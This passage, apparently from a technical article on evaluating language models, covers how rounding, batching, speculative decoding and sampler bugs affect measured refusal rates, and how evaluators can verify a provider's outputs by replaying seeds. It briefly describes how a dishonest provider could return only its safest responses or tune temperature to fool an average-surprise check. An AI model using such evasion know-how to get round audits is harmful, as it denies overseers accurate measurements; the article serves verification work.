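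An independent coin toss for each of the 30 questions would give a standard deviation of 9.13 points. Rounding in long chains of reasoning therefore seems to have acted much like a random seed. An evaluator who reports a single greedy run is reporting one random draw per question, with no error bar.

One of their examples shows why sampling is less sensitive than greedy decoding. At the token where two greedy runs diverged, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in the other "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore switches from always choosing "know" to always choosing "have", but a random sampler's probabilities for the two words change by only about three percentage points.

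Such shifts can raise or lower the rate of a behaviour, and they change from batch to batch. There is no obvious reason for them to favour refusals over compliance, but they are not guaranteed to cancel. An evaluator can check their effect by running the same test at two batch sizes, with enough responses to detect a difference that matters. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several random runs, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run.

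A rate can change systematically if the tested model uses a different number format from the deployed one. For example, a version with 4-bit weights is a different policy.

### What speculative decoding guarantees

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the target model computes its probabilities for all of them in one pass. The software uses the earlier maximal coupling rule to keep or replace each proposed token, and discards all proposals after the first replacement. Each token is therefore sampled with the target model's probability given the preceding text, so a poor draft model slows the system but, apart from rounding, does not change any measured rate.

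The text for a given seed can still depend on the draft model, as in the earlier Gemma example, so a provider who updates the draft model can change the target model's seeded output. Daliri and colleagues avoid this with a shared race, in which the software keeps proposed tokens only until one differs from the target's own winner, so the final text is the same as the target would produce alone. Kobus and Gündüz also propose a race-based method.

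The shared race is slightly slower than a maximal coupling because it matches less often. If the match probabilities were 0.873 and 0.90 at every step, as in the earlier example, and the draft model proposed four tokens at a time, each pass of the target model would produce an average of 3.9 tokens with the shared race and 4.1 with a maximal coupling.

*List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) extends the race to several drafts at once. Its guarantee for seeded text is weaker, because the next token can still depend on which drafts match the text so far. *On the SPOT* (2026) applies the race to diffusion language models, with a separate row of Gumbel noise for every position in the response. It proves that, for fixed noise, the output does not depend on the draft model.

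A software update can also change the text a seed produces without changing any rate. For example, *Avoid eager recovery sampling in speculative rejection* (masterFoad, 2026) proposes that vLLM draw replacement tokens by inverse-CDF sampling instead of an exponential race. The probabilities would stay the same, but a seed saved under the old version could give different text under the new one. Anyone who saves seeds should also save the software version and the name of the draft model.

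### Bugs and shortcuts that affect results

Some faults do change the policy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled and went undetected for weeks. Some responses to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. *DiFR* also cites tests of companies that host the Kimi K2 model, in which some hosts' tool use was only 61–72% similar to a reference version's. A refusal rate measured on one host may therefore not apply to another.

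Other shortcuts make responses depend on each other, though each response is still sampled exactly. For one type of AMD chip, vLLM's code draws a single row of exponential numbers at each step and uses it for every request in the batch, but only if no request has a seed or uses top-k or top-p. If an evaluator sends many copies of one prompt and the server processes them in step, the responses will be identical apart from rounding differences. Giving each request its own seed avoids this.

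### Tests for a sampler

An evaluator who runs the model can test the sampler directly by supplying known probabilities in place of the network's. The table uses the running example (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) where possible.

| Test | Result from a correct sampler | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 100,000 tokens | About 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000, with standard errors of 155, 145 and 95 | Wrong probabilities |
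| Run two unseeded requests in one batch | The same token 46% of the time | Noise shared between requests |
| Draw two tokens in a row, with A and B equally likely | AA, AB, BA and BB 25% of the time each | Noise reused between steps |
| Race one likely token against many very unlikely ones | Unlikely tokens win as often as their combined probability predicts | 32-bit cutoff |
| Run one seed alone and in a full batch, with the same probabilities | The same tokens | Noise tied to the batch position |

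The tests have to use the same settings as the evaluation. On Nvidia GPUs, vLLM can use a fast sampler called FlashInfer for unseeded requests with top-k or top-p. FlashInfer doesn't accept a seed for each request, so vLLM uses a different sampler for seeded requests. The two samplers should give the same probabilities, but a bug may affect only one of them.

The evaluator can also test the software on complete responses. The surprise of a token is −log p, and its average over correct draws equals the entropy of the next-token distribution. At each step, the evaluator subtracts the entropy from the surprise of the sampled token. The differences should average close to zero. In the running example, the entropy is 0.90, but the average surprise would be 0.69 if the software used temperature 0.5 by mistake.

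This test needs the probabilities after temperature and truncation. By default, vLLM returns the probabilities from before those steps, which would make a correct sampler appear faulty. Importance weights calculated from those probabilities would also be wrong.

### Checking a run by replaying its seeds

Regenerating a response is a poor check, because one harmless rounding difference can change all the later text. *DiFR* avoids this by checking each token given the saved text before it. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model feeds in the prompt and saved response, computes the logits at every position in a single pass, and reruns each race with the original seed.

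If the verifier's race picks the same token, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the winner's value minus the claimed token's value in the Gumbel form of the race. In the earlier example at temperature 1, the three tokens had values of −0.41, 0 and −1.61, so token 2 won. A provider that returned token 1 would get a score of 0.41, and one that returned token 3 would get 1.61. Rounding usually causes small gaps, while a wrong seed or a different model causes larger or more frequent ones.

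Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The method distinguished 4-bit versions from the originals almost perfectly with 300 output tokens. Detecting a wrong seed took 100–500 tokens, and detecting subtler changes took thousands. When the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware, the method's basic score didn't reliably distinguish temperature 1.1 from temperature 1 on the largest model. Matching the provider's hardware and software fixed this.

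If the evaluator chooses the seeds in advance, replay can also detect a provider that generates several responses and returns only the safest, because responses from other seeds would fail the check. But the verifier needs the model's weights, so the developer of a closed model would have to give a trusted third party access to them.

### When the interface hides seeds and probabilities

Without seeds, an outside evaluator can't share noise between models or spread responses evenly, so they can only sample independently. How well they can check the provider depends mainly on whether the model's weights are public.

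If they are, the evaluator can send requests at temperature 0 and replay the answers on a trusted copy without a seed. For random responses, Karvonen and colleagues suggest calculating the average surprise of the provider's tokens under the trusted copy. This method needs about five to ten times as many samples as seeded replay to detect some problems, such as 4-bit weights. A dishonest provider can also defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right.

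Two other tests from earlier work don't need seeds. Gao and colleagues test whether a set of the provider's responses and a set from the trusted copy could come from the same distribution. Zhu and colleagues take one response from the provider and about 100 from the trusted copy, and order them by a score based on token ranks. If the provider runs the right model, its response is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order.

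An evaluator has no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only compare the service with itself, by repeating a fixed set of prompts on different days and looking for changes in the measured rate. This detects only fairly large changes. With 1,000 independent responses on each of two days and a rate of about 10%, the difference has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so a shift of one point would usually go unnoticed. A fault present on both days would not show up.
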